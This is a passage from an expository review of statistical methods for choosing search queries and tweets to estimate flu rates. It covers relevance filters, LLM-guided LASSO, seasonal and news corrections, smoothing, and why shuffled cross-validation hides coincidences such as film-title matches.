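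| Correlation with flu above 0.4 | 165 | 2.14 |
| Correlation above 0.3 and similarity at least 1 standard deviation above average | 168 | 1.88 |

Selecting terms by relevance alone worked less well than selecting them by correlation alone, and combining the two worked best. The combination's 12% advantage over correlation alone was not statistically significant. With a more flexible model, a Gaussian process, the combination significantly reduced the error, from 2.20 to 1.57. These figures make every method look somewhat better than it is, because they use whichever cut-off did best on the test seasons.

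The filter removed queries such as "heating oil", "snow rock" and "florence and the machine lungs". It also removed a query about a celebrity that accounted for an estimated 48% of the unfiltered model's flu estimate in one week of the 2012–13 season, when the model overestimated flu. The unfiltered model had kept this query despite training on more than five years of data. The filter also rejected "flu season" and "flu vaccine nhs", which are about flu but which people probably type when they want information.

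The results depended on describing the target narrowly. Two other sets of words for flu infection gave errors of 1.86 and 1.79. Words for health in general gave an error of 2.24, slightly worse than using correlation alone. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia instead of tweets gave 2.12, and they favoured formal words such as "sanatorium" and "dispensary".

A more recent filter compares whole phrases. In *DeformTime*, a paper on a forecasting model, Shu and Lampos (2024) began with 22,071 health-related queries and used the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each one into a single embedding. They did the same for a set of flu expressions, such as "flu symptoms", and kept the 1,000 queries closest to each expression for England, or the closest 500 for two American regions. This left 4,398 queries for England and 2,479 for the American regions. A cut-off by rank limits the length of the list,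 but it can keep queries that are only weakly related to flu. They then required the remaining queries to correlate with flu over the five most recent seasons in the training data, which makes a query that matched flu by coincidence in one season less likely to pass.

### Relevance scores from language models

Newer methods use a large language model to judge relevance directly. *LLM-Select* (Jeong et al., 2025) found that language models could choose variables about as well as LASSO without seeing the training data.

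*LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A language model gives each variable a penalty score between 0.1, for one it rates as highly predictive, and 1, for one of little importance. Ordinary LASSO penalises all non-zero weights equally, but *LLM-Lasso* multiplies the penalty on each weight by the variable's score raised to a power η. With η = 0, every multiplier is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary LASSO. With η = 2, a score of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 0.01, so the favoured variable can enter the model much more easily. Zhang and colleagues chose η by cross-validation, the repeated splitting into training and test data that Lampos used on the open list.

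Including η = 0 among the options guarantees only that the cross-validation error of *LLM-Lasso* is no higher than ordinary LASSO's, although Zhang and colleagues state that their method can never do worse. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated data with 1,000 variables, of which 20 mattered, and only 100 or 250 observations. When the relevance scores were poor, the errors in *LLM-Lasso*'s estimated weights were up to 1.64 times as large as ordinary LASSO's. With so few observations, cross-validation sometimes gave bad scores too much influence. Skinner and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that can reduce the scores' influence to zero if they conflict with the data. With random scores, this method did about as well as it did without scores.

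Zhang and colleagues tested their method on biomedical data, and Skinner and colleagues used simulations and data on kidney injury. Neither tried search terms, where both safeguards could make the problem of coincident events worse. A language model would presumably rate "harri" as irrelevant to flu, but in the July 2009 tweets "harri" improved the estimates on shuffled test days. A method that reduces the influence of the model's scores when they conflict with the data would then discount a correct judgement. If the target has occurred only once, it is safer to fix the influence of the scores in advance than to tune it on that occurrence.

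Skinner and colleagues also warn that the language model must not have had access to the training data. This is hard to ensure for a famous epidemic, because the model's own training text may include published lists of the terms that correlated with it.

### Penalising suspect terms

Priedhorsky and colleagues had already tried graded penalties on search data to reduce what they call deceptiveness, the share of an estimate that comes from coincidence rather than a real link with the target. Deceptiveness ranges from 0, when the estimate is all signal, to 1, when it is all noise. As an example of the risk, they cite a correlation between flu and tweets about zombies. A model that used these tweets might work well until a new zombie film came out.

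It is impossible to know how deceptive a real search term truly is, so the researchers estimated this from the term's Wikipedia distance from flu. They converted distances of 1 to 7 into values from 0.05 to 0.95 in equal steps, assuming that a high correlation is more likely to be a coincidence if the subject is far from flu.

They then used these values in a form of ridge regression, which finds the weights that minimise

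Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ κᵢβᵢ²

The first part is the model's squared error, where y is the actual flu rate and ŷ is the estimate. The second part penalises large weights. In it, βᵢ is the weight of term i, λ sets the penalty's overall strength, and κᵢ adjusts the penalty for that term. In plain ridge regression every κᵢ is 1. Priedhorsky and colleagues tried three versions in which κᵢ was the term's deceptiveness, the square of its deceptiveness, or the fourth power. A fourth version used a light penalty for terms up to distance 3 and the full penalty for the rest.

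Suppose two terms have identical search histories, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 7. Plain ridge regression would give them equal weights. With a penalty proportional to deceptiveness, the weights would be in the ratio 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. With a penalty proportional to deceptiveness squared, the ratio would be 361 to 1, which almost removes the distant term. Unlike a filter, the method still allows a distant term to contribute if it explains something that closer ones do not.

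The experiment used American flu data for the five seasons from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Models trained on seasons from the first three and then estimated the fourth and fifth without being refitted. Priedhorsky and colleagues tested every combination of four choices, 225 in all:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Terms | 500 artificial series; 457 Google queries taken automatically from article titles; 349 Google topics matched to articles by hand |
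| Training data | One, two or three seasons |
| Error added to the deceptiveness values | None, 5%, 15%, 40% or 100% |
| Regression | Plain ridge, or one of four versions with adjusted penalties |

With the artificial series, the method could be tested on data whose deceptiveness was known exactly. Each series mixed the real flu rate with random noise and patterns that might mislead a model, such as bursts of media interest, slow drifts and yearly cycles. Some of these patterns began only after the training period, so no correlation calculated during training could have revealed them.

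When the deceptiveness values contained little or no added error, the models with adjusted penalties had a median error of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for plain ridge regression. The American flu rate, measured as a percentage of doctor visits, ranges from 1–2% in summer to 7–8% in a severe season. With 40% or 100% error added, the median rose to 0.41 and the worst result was 2.7, far worse than anything plain ridge regression produced.

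Even that 0.41 is lower than 0.46, so knowing which terms to distrust may not explain the whole gain. All the models used the same λ, but the adjusted versions multiplied it by values below 1 for most terms, which made their overall penalty lighter. That alone could account for some of the improvement.

The gains were much smaller on real searches. The adjusted models did a median of 2.1 times as well as plain ridge regression on the artificial series, but only 1.06 times as well on Google topics, where individual results ranged from 0.6 to 2.3, so some models got worse. Squaring the deceptiveness worked better than using it directly, but the fourth power was frequently worse than no adjustment. The most practical result was that automatically generated queries with adjusted penalties performed as well as or better than hand-matched topics did under plain ridge regression, which could save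 the labour of matching topics by hand.

Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker gains. Wikipedia distance only roughly measures deceptiveness, and most of the real terms were already close to flu because they came from articles linked to "Influenza". The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the method would perform on an open list with many films and festivals, where it might have more to correct.

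### Relevant terms that mislead

All these methods assume that a relevant term is less likely to mislead. Five of Priedhorsky and colleagues' own models are a good counterexample. They built each one from a single Google query about being contagious, such as "flu contagious" or "how long are you contagious".

All five fitted American flu well for three seasons, then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two. Any sensible relevance filter would keep "flu contagious", and a penalty based on relevance would hardly affect it. The query is about flu but is still deceptive in their sense of the word. They acknowledge that deceptiveness itself is unrelated to meaning, and that their stand-in for it may not work in other applications.

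Relevance is also little help when every candidate has a plausible link to the target. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) grouped 42 American search terms, all about flu, by the shape of their curves during the 2009–10 pandemic, then used the groups to estimate flu in later years. One group of nine terms did better than the full list in four of six test periods, equally well in one and worse in one. It explained 90–97% of the variation in flu over the six periods, while random sets of nine explained 56–81% on average, so its small size alone does not account for its advantage.

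This group included "flu prevention", while "flu precautions" was in another group that followed media coverage more closely than it followed cases. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and Mesquita and colleagues concede that nobody would necessarily have predicted the grouping. Searches in both groups rose sharply in early 2009, but only the group with "flu prevention" had a substantial second rise. Data that ended after the first peak would not have shown this difference.

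## Removing seasons, trends and news-driven searching

An analyst can also reduce false matches by adjusting the series before comparing them. A term's weekly share of searches reflects searches by people who are ill, but it may also contain a slow drift, a yearly cycle, surges after news reports and random noise. Each standard correction targets one of these. Searches for a film that opens in the week when flu peaks fit none of these categories, and most corrections do not remove them.

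### Trends

Two series that drift over time will often correlate even if they are unrelated. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule gave the example of the death rate in England and Wales and the proportion of marriages there that took place in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and about three quarters of the pairs passed the usual significance test for a relationship.

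This happens because r depends on distances from the average. In a series that rises steadily, most early values are below the average and most late values are above it. If both series rise, most of the products in the formula are positive, whatever happens from one week to the next.

A term's share of searches can drift as the population of users changes, and the target can drift too. *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2017) cites an American survey in which parent-reported autism became 30 times as common between 1997 and 2015. The true figure probably did not rise that much, because the diagnostic criteria and parents' understanding of them changed. Any search term that became steadily more popular in those years would correlate with the survey.

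The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, as in this invented example:

| Week | Target | Change | Term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 13 | +3 | 23 | +3 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 26 | +3 |
| 4 | 17 | +3 | 27 | +1 |
| 5 | 18 | +1 | 28 | +1 |

The levels have a correlation of 0.96, but the changes have a correlation of exactly 0. Both series rise, but larger rises in one don't tend to coincide with larger or smaller rises in the other.

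Taking the change from one value to the next also makes noise more prominent, which can hide a real relationship. Suppose a symptom word follows an epidemic curve with a standard deviation of two weeks, in 24 weeks of data, and independent weekly noise reduces its correlation with the target to 0.90. The correlation between the weekly changes would then be only about 0.53, because the epidemic changes little from week to week, while the difference between two noisy values has twice the noise variance of either one. Subtracting a fitted line or a long moving average adds less noise but removes only slow drift.

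### Seasons

To remove a yearly cycle, an analyst can average the values for each calendar week over several years and subtract that average. The remainder shows whether a week was unusual for the time of year. A query such as "high school basketball", which rises every winter, then matches flu only if it rises more than usual in winters when flu is unusually bad.

Tran and Sakuma (2019), in *Seasonal-adjustment Based Feature Selection Method for Predicting Epidemic*, built a selection method on this idea and applied it to the 2.5 million most frequent searches on Yahoo! Japan. They first converted each share x to ln(x/(1 − x)), which spreads out very small values, and then split every series into three components:

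- The trend is the average of the past 52 weeks.
- The seasonal component is the typical value for each week of the year, after dividing by the trend.
- The irregular component is whatever remains after dividing by both.

The method gives each term two scores, one for how well changes in its trend match changes in the disease's trend and one for how well the irregular components match. It then multiplies each score by the correlation between the two seasonal components, counting negative correlations as zero. An unrelated term with an irregular correlation of 0.6 and a seasonal correlation of 0.2 would score 0.12, while a relevant term with correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 would score 0.45. A term therefore needs to share the disease's seasonal pattern as well as match its departures from that pattern.

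Tran and Sakuma chose terms and fitted models on data from 2007 to March 2014, then tested them on the next 94 weeks. They compared the results with those from an elastic net, Google's original method, and a method by Hansen that ranks terms by their correlation with the target after subtracting its usual seasonal pattern.

| Disease | Correlation in the test period | Best of the other three methods | Selected terms that were relevant |
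|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.99 | 0.99 | 40 of 40 |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 0.98 | 0.98 | 22 of 22 |
| Herpangina (mouth blisters) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 19 of 28 |
| Gastroenteritis | 0.96 | 0.87 | 33 of 33 |
| Fifth disease | 0.93 | 0.76 | 10 of 11 |
| Pharyngoconjunctival fever | 0.91 | 0.76 | 8 of 14 |
| Strep throat | 0.86 | 0.91 | 11 of 46 |
| Mycoplasma pneumonia | 0.83 | 0.89 | 3 of 12 |
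| Epidemic keratoconjunctivitis (an eye infection) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 11 of 25 |
| Chickenpox | 0.77 | 0.78 | 7 of 18 |

The last column adds the terms selected for the trend to those selected for the irregular component, so it counts some terms twice. Tran and Sakuma report the best result for seven diseases, but two (influenza and hand, foot and mouth disease) are ties. The gains for the other five are substantial.

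The method was less successful at excluding irrelevant terms. The chickenpox model included the lyrics of a pop song, an electric toothbrush and a PlayStation accessory, and the model for pharyngoconjunctival fever included "riders jacket" and "hachioji castle". Google's simpler method selected only two terms for strep throat, but both were relevant. Tran and Sakuma explain that the irregular component of some diseases is mostly noise, so it does little to distinguish relevant terms from irrelevant ones.

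Hansen's method did much worse. Only 6 of its 99 flu terms were relevant, and it selected no relevant terms for eight of the ten diseases. Hansen had tested it on 100 queries that already correlated with flu. With 2.5 million candidates, many unrelated terms matched what remained after the seasonal pattern was removed.

Seasonal adjustment also needs several years of data. The 52-week average uses up the first year, and a seasonal pattern estimated from a single year only reproduces that year's data. Lampos's 24 weeks of tweets would have been far too few for this.

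### The academic year

Some seasonal patterns in health searches come from students. Gillis and Garrison (2022), in *Confounding Effect of Undergraduate Semester–Driven “Academic” Internet Searches*, noticed that Americans search for many technical terms less in summer and over the winter break, and more around final exams. Searches for "thermodynamics", which is unrelated to health, follow the same pattern. Relevance filters don't help, because a student and a patient may both search for "Staphylococcus".

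To remove the pattern, Gillis and Garrison used Fourier analysis, which represents a series as a sum of waves with different periods. As a control, they chose terms that students search for but patients rarely do: "gram stain", "gram positive" and "gram negative", which come from a laboratory test for classifying bacteria. They estimated how strongly the control's waves were present in each health term, subtracted that amount and reassembled the series.

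The control pattern explained 73.8% of the variation in searches for "Staphylococcus" and 55% in the average of 56 other bacterial names. Searches for five bacterial names had a clear academic cycle, and none had a visible season after that cycle was removed. "Hypertension" and "myocardial infarction" also lost their obvious yearly cycles, but "depression" kept a winter peak. An analyst who had matched the unfiltered searches with a winter disease might have been measuring the academic calendar.

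The result depends on whether the control terms follow the same seasonal cycle as the term being corrected. If medical and engineering students have different exam dates, subtracting one group's search pattern from the other's leaves part of the cycle in place or creates a new one. Exam dates have less effect on searches for everyday symptom words, which is a reason to prefer them to technical names.

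### Smoothing

Smoothing reduces random noise, and it nearly always makes correlations look better. For example, the mean correlation of the 41 hand-picked flu words rose from 0.69 to 0.89 with a fifteen-day average, the longest that Lampos tried.

However, when Lampos fitted weights to the words in one region and tested them in the others, the correlations were highest with a five-day window and declined with longer ones. The rise to 0.89 therefore does not show that a fifteen-day average measures flu better.

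Smoothing strengthens coincidental correlations because it spreads a brief spike over more days, making it look more like an epidemic curve. Suppose a 168-day period contains one epidemic, which stays above half its peak height for 33 days, and people mention a television programme only on the day the epidemic peaks. The correlation between the daily mentions and the epidemic is 0.19. A seven-day average spreads the spike over a week and raises the correlation to 0.50, without any further mentions of the programme. A fifteen-day average raises it to 0.72.

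Smoothing also lowers the effective sample size, so that 0.72 is weaker evidence than it looks. The safest choice is to add up the term's counts over the same intervals as the target, usually weeks, without further smoothing. If more smoothing is necessary, the analyst should choose the window before seeing the correlations.

### Searches that follow the news

According to Priedhorsky and colleagues, Google searches for measles in the United States were ten times as high in early 2015 as at any other time in a five-year period, although cases had peaked in 2014. The surge coincided with an outbreak linked to two Disney theme parks. Zipprich, Winter and colleagues (2015) report in *Measles Outbreak* that California's health department announced the outbreak on 7 January, when it had confirmed seven cases in the state. In *Measles*, Clemmons, Gastanaduy and colleagues (2015) counted 159 cases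 nationwide between 4 January and 2 April, so hardly any of the people searching can have had the disease.

Priedhorsky and colleagues call news-driven searching the "Oprah effect", after the television presenter Oprah Winfrey. It is easiest to see when news coverage and cases peak at different times. During the swine flu pandemic in the United States, coverage peaked in late April 2009 and cases in October or November. In a 2021 version of their study, Mesquita and colleagues found that searches for "flu" had a correlation of 0.85 with news coverage but only 0.27 with confirmed cases.

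A term that worked for years can become less reliable when the news changes. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* uses rank correlation to compare Google searches about flu with official figures for influenza-like illness. The correlation fell from 0.902 in the year before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19 to 0.643 in the year after. The correlation between flu searches and media coverage of flu barely changed, going from 0.707 to 0.746. In six of the first 13 weeks of the pandemic, searches exceeded the upper limit of a forecast based on the previous four years.

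Media coverage is a plausible cause, but the target may also have changed. COVID-19 causes many of the symptoms that doctors record as ILI, so the official figures no longer measured quite the same thing. The earlier correlation of 0.707 shows that flu searches already followed media coverage fairly closely before the pandemic.

### Tweets about flu shots

Culotta (2010), in *Detecting influenza outbreaks by analyzing Twitter messages*, found that "flu shot" had a correlation above 0.90 with American flu rates. People get flu shots when they are well, and a vaccine recall or policy announcement could increase mentions without any rise in illness. Culotta called choosing keywords by correlation "flawed" for this reason. In a longer version of the work, *Lightweight methods to estimate influenza rates and alcohol sales volume*, Culotta says more mildly that the method can be problematic.

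The longer version includes a test on 36 weeks of tweets from the 2009–10 season. Culotta fitted a simple model to the first 20 weeks and used it to estimate the other 16. All counts below exclude tweets that mention "swine" or "H1N1".

| Tweets counted | Correlation, first 20 weeks | Correlation, last 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| "flu" | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| "flu" with "shot" | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| "flu" with "vaccine" | 0.97 | −0.3 |
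| "flu" without "shot", "vaccine", "season" or a web link | 0.95 | 0.92 |

"Flu" with "vaccine" fitted the first 20 weeks as well as "flu" did, then moved in the wrong direction. When Culotta reversed the order of the weeks, its correlation was 0.13 in training and 0.97 in testing, so its performance depended on which part of a single epidemic was used for training. Removing the suspect words hardly improved the estimates from "flu", so a test on that season revealed little of the risk from those words.

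To remedy this, Culotta judged each tweet instead of each word. He labelled 206 tweets that contained "flu", "cough", "headache" or "sore throat". Of these, 160 reported that someone had symptoms, and the other 46 were news, jokes or remarks about cough drops. He then trained a logistic regression on the words in these tweets to estimate the probability that a new tweet reported symptoms. It classified about 84% of tweets correctly, a modest improvement on the 78% it would have got right by calling every tweet a symptom report.

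On the real data, the classifier made no difference to the correlation, perhaps because no large false alarm occurred in those weeks. Culotta therefore simulated one by adding random copies of 1,000 misleading tweets, mostly from news services, to a set of 3.45 million tweets, up to 100,000 at a time. The mean squared error of the flu estimates was 0.077 without the classifier, 0.035 when each tweet was weighted by the probability the classifier assigned it, and 0.023 when only tweets with a probability above 0.5 counted. With 100,000 added tweets, about 3% of the total, all three versions produced a false epidemic.

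Filtering individual messages can remove the effect of some coincident events that corrections for trends and seasons cannot. Culotta also estimated alcohol sales from tweets, and "hangover" had a correlation of −0.93 with sales over seven months. He suspected that this was partly due to the film *The Hangover*, released in June 2009, and suggested that a filter might help. The other words in a tweet often show which meaning of "hangover" is intended, but a search query rarely contains enough words for that.

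### Subtracting the effect of news

Researchers have to estimate the effect of news on search queries from the query counts themselves. Google's flu service used "spike detectors", which compared the latest searches for each query with their past variation and removed sudden jumps. *Google Disease Trends*, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, explains that most surges caused by news lasted three to seven days and that Google designed the detectors for surges of that length. In the 2012–13 season, searches for several flu queries stayed high for months, the detectors did not remove them, and the service overestimated flu.

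Copeland and colleagues attributed the long surge to media coverage and proposed using a separate measure of flu news to reduce the influence of affected queries. A detector that removed longer surges would not have solved the problem, because epidemics also last for months.

Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, took the news-measure approach further. Early in the pandemic, they had no reliable case counts on which to train a model, so they combined searches for 19 symptoms, weighted by how often patients had each one, with searches for the disease itself. They then estimated how much of this search score came from concern instead of infection:

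1. Using the previous 56 days, fit a model that predicts each day's search score from the scores of the two days before.
2. Fit a second model that also uses the share of news articles about COVID-19 on the same day and the two days before.
3. Predict the next day's score with both models and call the sizes of their errors ε₁ and ε₂.
4. If the second model is more accurate, multiply the search score by γ = ε₂/ε₁. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

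For example, if the errors were 0.010 and 0.008, γ would be 0.8 and the correction would remove 20% of the score. Lampos and colleagues also averaged γ over seven days to prevent sudden changes.

Across eight countries, the correction lowered the score by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks on either side of its peak and by 3.3% at other times. In England, it raised the score's correlation with weekly swab tests of patients, many of whom had no COVID-19 symptoms, from 0.816 to 0.855. This is a small gain over a few months of data, but the swabs were a better standard than confirmed cases, which depended on who could get a test.

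Step 4 is the weak point, because a 20% improvement in the forecast from adding news does not mean that worried people made 20% of the searches. News coverage also rises because more people are ill, so the correction can remove genuine signal. If concern grows steadily, the previous two days' searches may already predict it, so news adds little to the forecast and the correction leaves in most of the searches made out of concern.

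Mesquita and colleagues grouped terms instead of using subtraction. In the 2009–10 flu data, one group had a correlation of 0.78 with cases and 0.60 with news, while another had 0.16 with cases and 0.83 with news. "Flu treatment" was in the first group and "oseltamivir", a flu drug, was in the second, possibly because journalists use the drug's name more than patients do.

They repeated the exercise with 63 search terms for COVID-19 in Spain, training on the first wave of 2020 and testing on the second. A linear model that used only the case-related group explained 96% of the variation in the second wave, compared with 46% for a model that used every term. This comparison overstates the method's advantage. The data used to form the groups ran to September, but the second wave had begun in June, so they had already used part of the test period to decide which terms belonged together.

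All these news corrections depend on measuring coverage of the right subject. Subtracting the effect of flu news, for example, would not remove searches for a Harry Potter film from the data.

### A film in the week of the peak

The invented five-week example from the beginning shows how the other corrections affect such a film title. The flu rate was 20, 40, 90, 40 and 10, and the title's counts were 0, 1, 12, 2 and 0. Suppose these weeks were in July, when flu is normally flat, and nobody mentioned the film in earlier years.

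| Correction | "fever" and flu | Film title and flu |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Subtract a straight-line trend | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Compare week-to-week changes | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Subtract the usual level for July | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Removing trends and seasons does not lower the film's correlation with flu. Interest in the film rises and falls in the same weeks as flu, so the changes in the two series also match, and there is no long-term trend to remove. Subtracting the usual July level lowers every week by the same amount, which does not change r. A spike detector might catch this film, because its surge lasts only a week, but would miss a film that people discussed throughout the epidemic.

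Seasonal adjustment can make a coincident-event match stronger. Suppose a record contains four identical winter epidemics and one summer epidemic of the same size and shape, and mentions of a film match the summer epidemic exactly. If the peaks are narrow, the correlation between the mentions and the whole record is about 1/√5, or 0.45, because the mentions miss four of the five peaks. Perfect seasonal adjustment removes the winter epidemics, which were the evidence against the film, and the correlation rises to 1. An analyst who adjusts for seasons should therefore keep the original series and check whether a term that matches the adjusted target also rose in the ordinary epidemics.

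## Fitting the model and testing it on occurrences it has not seen

Some coincident-event matches remain in the data even after a study restricts the candidate terms and adjusts the series, so the study also needs to test its model on data the model has not seen. Lampos's test of LASSO on the open list of stems missed such matches because of how it divided the days.

### Why shuffled days hide a coincidence

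*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains that test data must be independent of the data used for fitting, because they stand in for new data. Lampos shuffled the 168 days before splitting them into five parts, which made independence impossible. On average, 5.6 of the seven days in the peak week went into the training data and the other 1.4 into the test data. The model could learn from Wednesday's data that tweets about Harry Potter go with a high flu rate, and then appear correct when tested on Thursday's. About 96% of test days had at least one neighbouring day in the training data.

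Smoothing made the overlap worse. After a seven-day moving average, the value for a test day is computed from some of the same tweets as the values for the six days on either side. Nine or ten of those twelve days would normally be in the training data, so some of the tweets used to test the model had also been used to train it.

A model can do well in such a test just by identifying the date. The flu rate on a hidden day is close to the rate on the days around it, so any word that marks the time of year will improve the estimate. "Bastil", for example, marks the middle of July.

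Hiding whole weeks instead of single days does not solve the problem. In another test, with the restricted list of stems, Lampos hid weeks 28 and 41 and got a correlation of 0.97. Week 28 ran from 6 to 12 July, just before the peak week. The training data included the weeks on both sides of week 28, so a word about the film could have passed this test as easily as a word about coughing.

### How selection methods treat a coincidence

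A poor test also affects which terms end up in the model, because most selection methods have settings that analysts choose by checking the error on held-out data.

The simplest method is to rank terms by their individual correlation with the target. As a baseline for later work, Lampos fitted regressions to the best term, the best two, and so on up to the best 300, and kept the number of terms that gave the smallest error on a separate set of days. Ranking ignores overlap between terms, so terms related to a single event can take many of the top places, as the film's thirteen stems did.

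LASSO considers all the terms together. It finds the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ |βᵢ|

The symbols are the same as in ridge regression, but the penalty uses each weight's absolute value instead of its square. As a result, a term that adds little to the others gets a weight of exactly zero.

Unless it is strong, the penalty does not remove a film title that improves the fit. In the invented five-week example, "fever" had a correlation of 0.99 with flu and the film title had one of 0.95. If we rescale all the series to the same variance and use no penalty, "fever" gets a weight of 0.71 and the film title gets 0.30, because the film title's sharp peak improves the estimate for week 3. As λ increases, both weights shrink, and the film title drops out only when the weight of "fever" has fallen to 0.41. An analyst who chose λ by testing on days from the same epidemic would have little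 reason to make the penalty that strong.

LASSO can also make a coincidence harder to notice, because it tends to keep one of several similar terms and discard the others. "Harri" was the only obvious Harry Potter stem among the twenty largest weights in any of the five rounds. A reader would see far fewer terms related to the film in those lists than in the ranking by correlation, even though the film was still influencing the estimates.

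### LASSO on resampled data

Bach (2008), in *Bolasso*, addressed a different weakness of LASSO. With a certain choice of penalty, LASSO selects every relevant variable with near certainty as the data grow, but it also continues to select irrelevant ones some of the time. If several independent datasets were available, an analyst could run LASSO on each and keep only the variables it selected every time. Bach's method imitates this with one dataset:

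1. Draw as many observations as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run LASSO on this resample and record which variables have non-zero weights.
3. Repeat many times. Bach normally used 128 resamples.
4. Keep the variables that LASSO selected in every resample, and fit an ordinary regression to them.

Lampos used a less strict version, which keeps a term if LASSO selects it in at least a minimum share of the resamples. He tried 21 values for this minimum, from 50% to 100%, and chose the one with the smallest error on a validation set. Requiring a term to be selected in every resample gave the smallest error on only three of 33 validation sets.

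Resampling can remove a term whose correlation depends on a few odd observations, but it is nearly useless against a coincident event. Bach's proof assumes independent observations, and all the resamples come from the same summer. With 168 days, only about one resample in 1,300 would omit all seven days of the peak week. Almost all the others would still include days when tweets about Harry Potter coincided with the peak in flu.

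The five rounds of Lampos's earlier LASSO test illustrate this, since each used a different 80% of the days. Keeping only the stems that made the top twenty in every round would have left "flu", "swine" and "harri", the last of which came from the film. Accepting stems that made it in four rounds out of five would have added "graduat", "hetero" and "sundai".

### Blocks and gaps

Statisticians have developed several ways to test a model on data in which neighbouring observations resemble each other. Blocked cross-validation keeps the observations in order and hides one continuous stretch at a time from the model. A refinement also removes the observations next to the hidden block from the training data. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) traces deleting a test point's neighbours to work by Burman and colleagues in 1994 and Racine in 2000. Rolling-origin evaluation always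 tests the model on data later than the data it was fitted to. As *Forecasting* (2020) describes it, the analyst fits the model to the early part of a series, tests it on what follows, then moves some of the test data into the training set and repeats.

Researchers disagree about how much time order matters when testing a model. Bergmeir and Benítez found that cross-validation estimated a model's error better than a single test at the end of the series, and that even the standard shuffled form caused no practical problem. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, object that this work used stationary series (those whose average, variance and autocorrelation do not change over time), most of them artificial. They also consider it unfair to compare several rounds of cross-validation with a single test period. In their own comparison, cross-validation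 worked for stationary artificial series, but tests that preserved time order gave the most accurate estimates for 62 real series.

According to *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, the theory in favour of shuffling covers only models that predict a series purely from its own past and have uncorrelated errors. A model based on search terms uses other data, and its errors are likely to last as long as the event that causes them, which would make them correlated.

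Evidence from Twitter also favours keeping the data in time order. In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?*, Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 1.5 million tweets in 13 languages, labelled by native speakers as negative, neutral or positive. They trained 138 models on earlier tweets and measured how well each one classified the tweets that came next, usually 10,000 of them. They then compared six ways of estimating that performance from the earlier tweets alone. Every form of cross-validation tended to overestimate it, while training on the older of these tweets and testing on the newer ones tended to underestimate it. Shuffled cross-validation was significantly worse than the blocked form, and Mozetič and colleagues advise against using it for time-ordered data. Shuffling is probably riskier in a flu study, because all the tweets in a week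 share one official flu rate, whereas each tweet in their study had its own label.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) reports that the effect of ignoring time order varies by subject across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. A test in time order has less training data in its early rounds, which can lower its score for reasons unrelated to coincidences. To control for this, the paper compares it with a test that uses training sets of the same sizes but shuffles the rows, so any remaining difference comes from the order.

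Blocks and gaps still do not help if the record contains only one epidemic, because a gap long enough to make the two sides independent would remove the rest of the epidemic. If Lampos had split his 168 days into five consecutive blocks, the first would have run from 22 June to 25 July and contained the peak. Holding out that block would have left almost no epidemic to train the model on. Holding out any other block would have meant training on the July epidemic and testing on a period without one.

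Lampos gave essentially this reason for shuffling in a later flu study, which covered 303 days but still only one large epidemic. He also ran one test in that study on consecutive days, from 19 September to 19 October 2009, when flu was within its normal range. The best set of terms had a typical error of 7.5 consultations per 100,000 people in the south of England. Such a test checks whether a model raises false alarms when flu is at normal levels, so a Harry Potter stem would pass it unless people happened to start tweeting about the films again during the test period.

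### Holding out whole occurrences

To catch a coincident-event match, the test has to use another occurrence of the target. For flu, that means another epidemic:

1. Divide the record at quiet points, so that each part contains one complete rise and fall of the target.
2. Set one part aside.
3. Select the terms, choose all the settings and fit the weights using only the other parts.
4. Estimate the target in the part set aside, and check whether each important term rose there too.
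5. Repeat with a different part set aside.

In the simple burst model, an unrelated term has a 1 in 24 chance of matching a new peak, so of 208 coincident terms, about 9 remain on average after one held-out occurrence and 0.4 after two. This works because the film and the epidemic are unrelated and so are unlikely to coincide again.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the held-out epidemic may already have helped to choose the terms. This happens if an analyst ranks terms on the whole record and holds out the epidemic only when fitting the weights. It also happens if the analyst removes the terms that fail in step 4 and then reports the revised model's error on the same epidemic. With three occurrences, the analyst can select terms on one, discard those that fail on another, and measure the finished model's error on the third.

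Setting aside an early epidemic and training on later ones is a reasonable way to check for coincidences. But to estimate how well the model will work in practice, all the training data should come from before the test period. Lampos and colleagues split their data this way in their study of searches and flu in England, but when they chose queries for the 2014–15 season by correlation alone, the query with the largest positive weight was a person's name.

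Seasonal matches can pass any number of these tests unless one of the held-out epidemics came at an unusual time of year.

### How Google chose 45 queries

Google Flu Trends had data from several flu seasons and shows what such a design can and cannot catch. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* describes how Google's researchers made weekly counts of the 50 million most common American queries from 2003 to 2008. They counted each exact wording separately, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different queries. The target was the percentage of doctor visits for ILI in each of nine regions, as reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

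For every query in every region, they fitted

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

Here P is the share of doctor visits that were for ILI, Q is the query's share of all searches, β₀ and β₁ are constants to estimate, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Tran and Sakuma also used this conversion.

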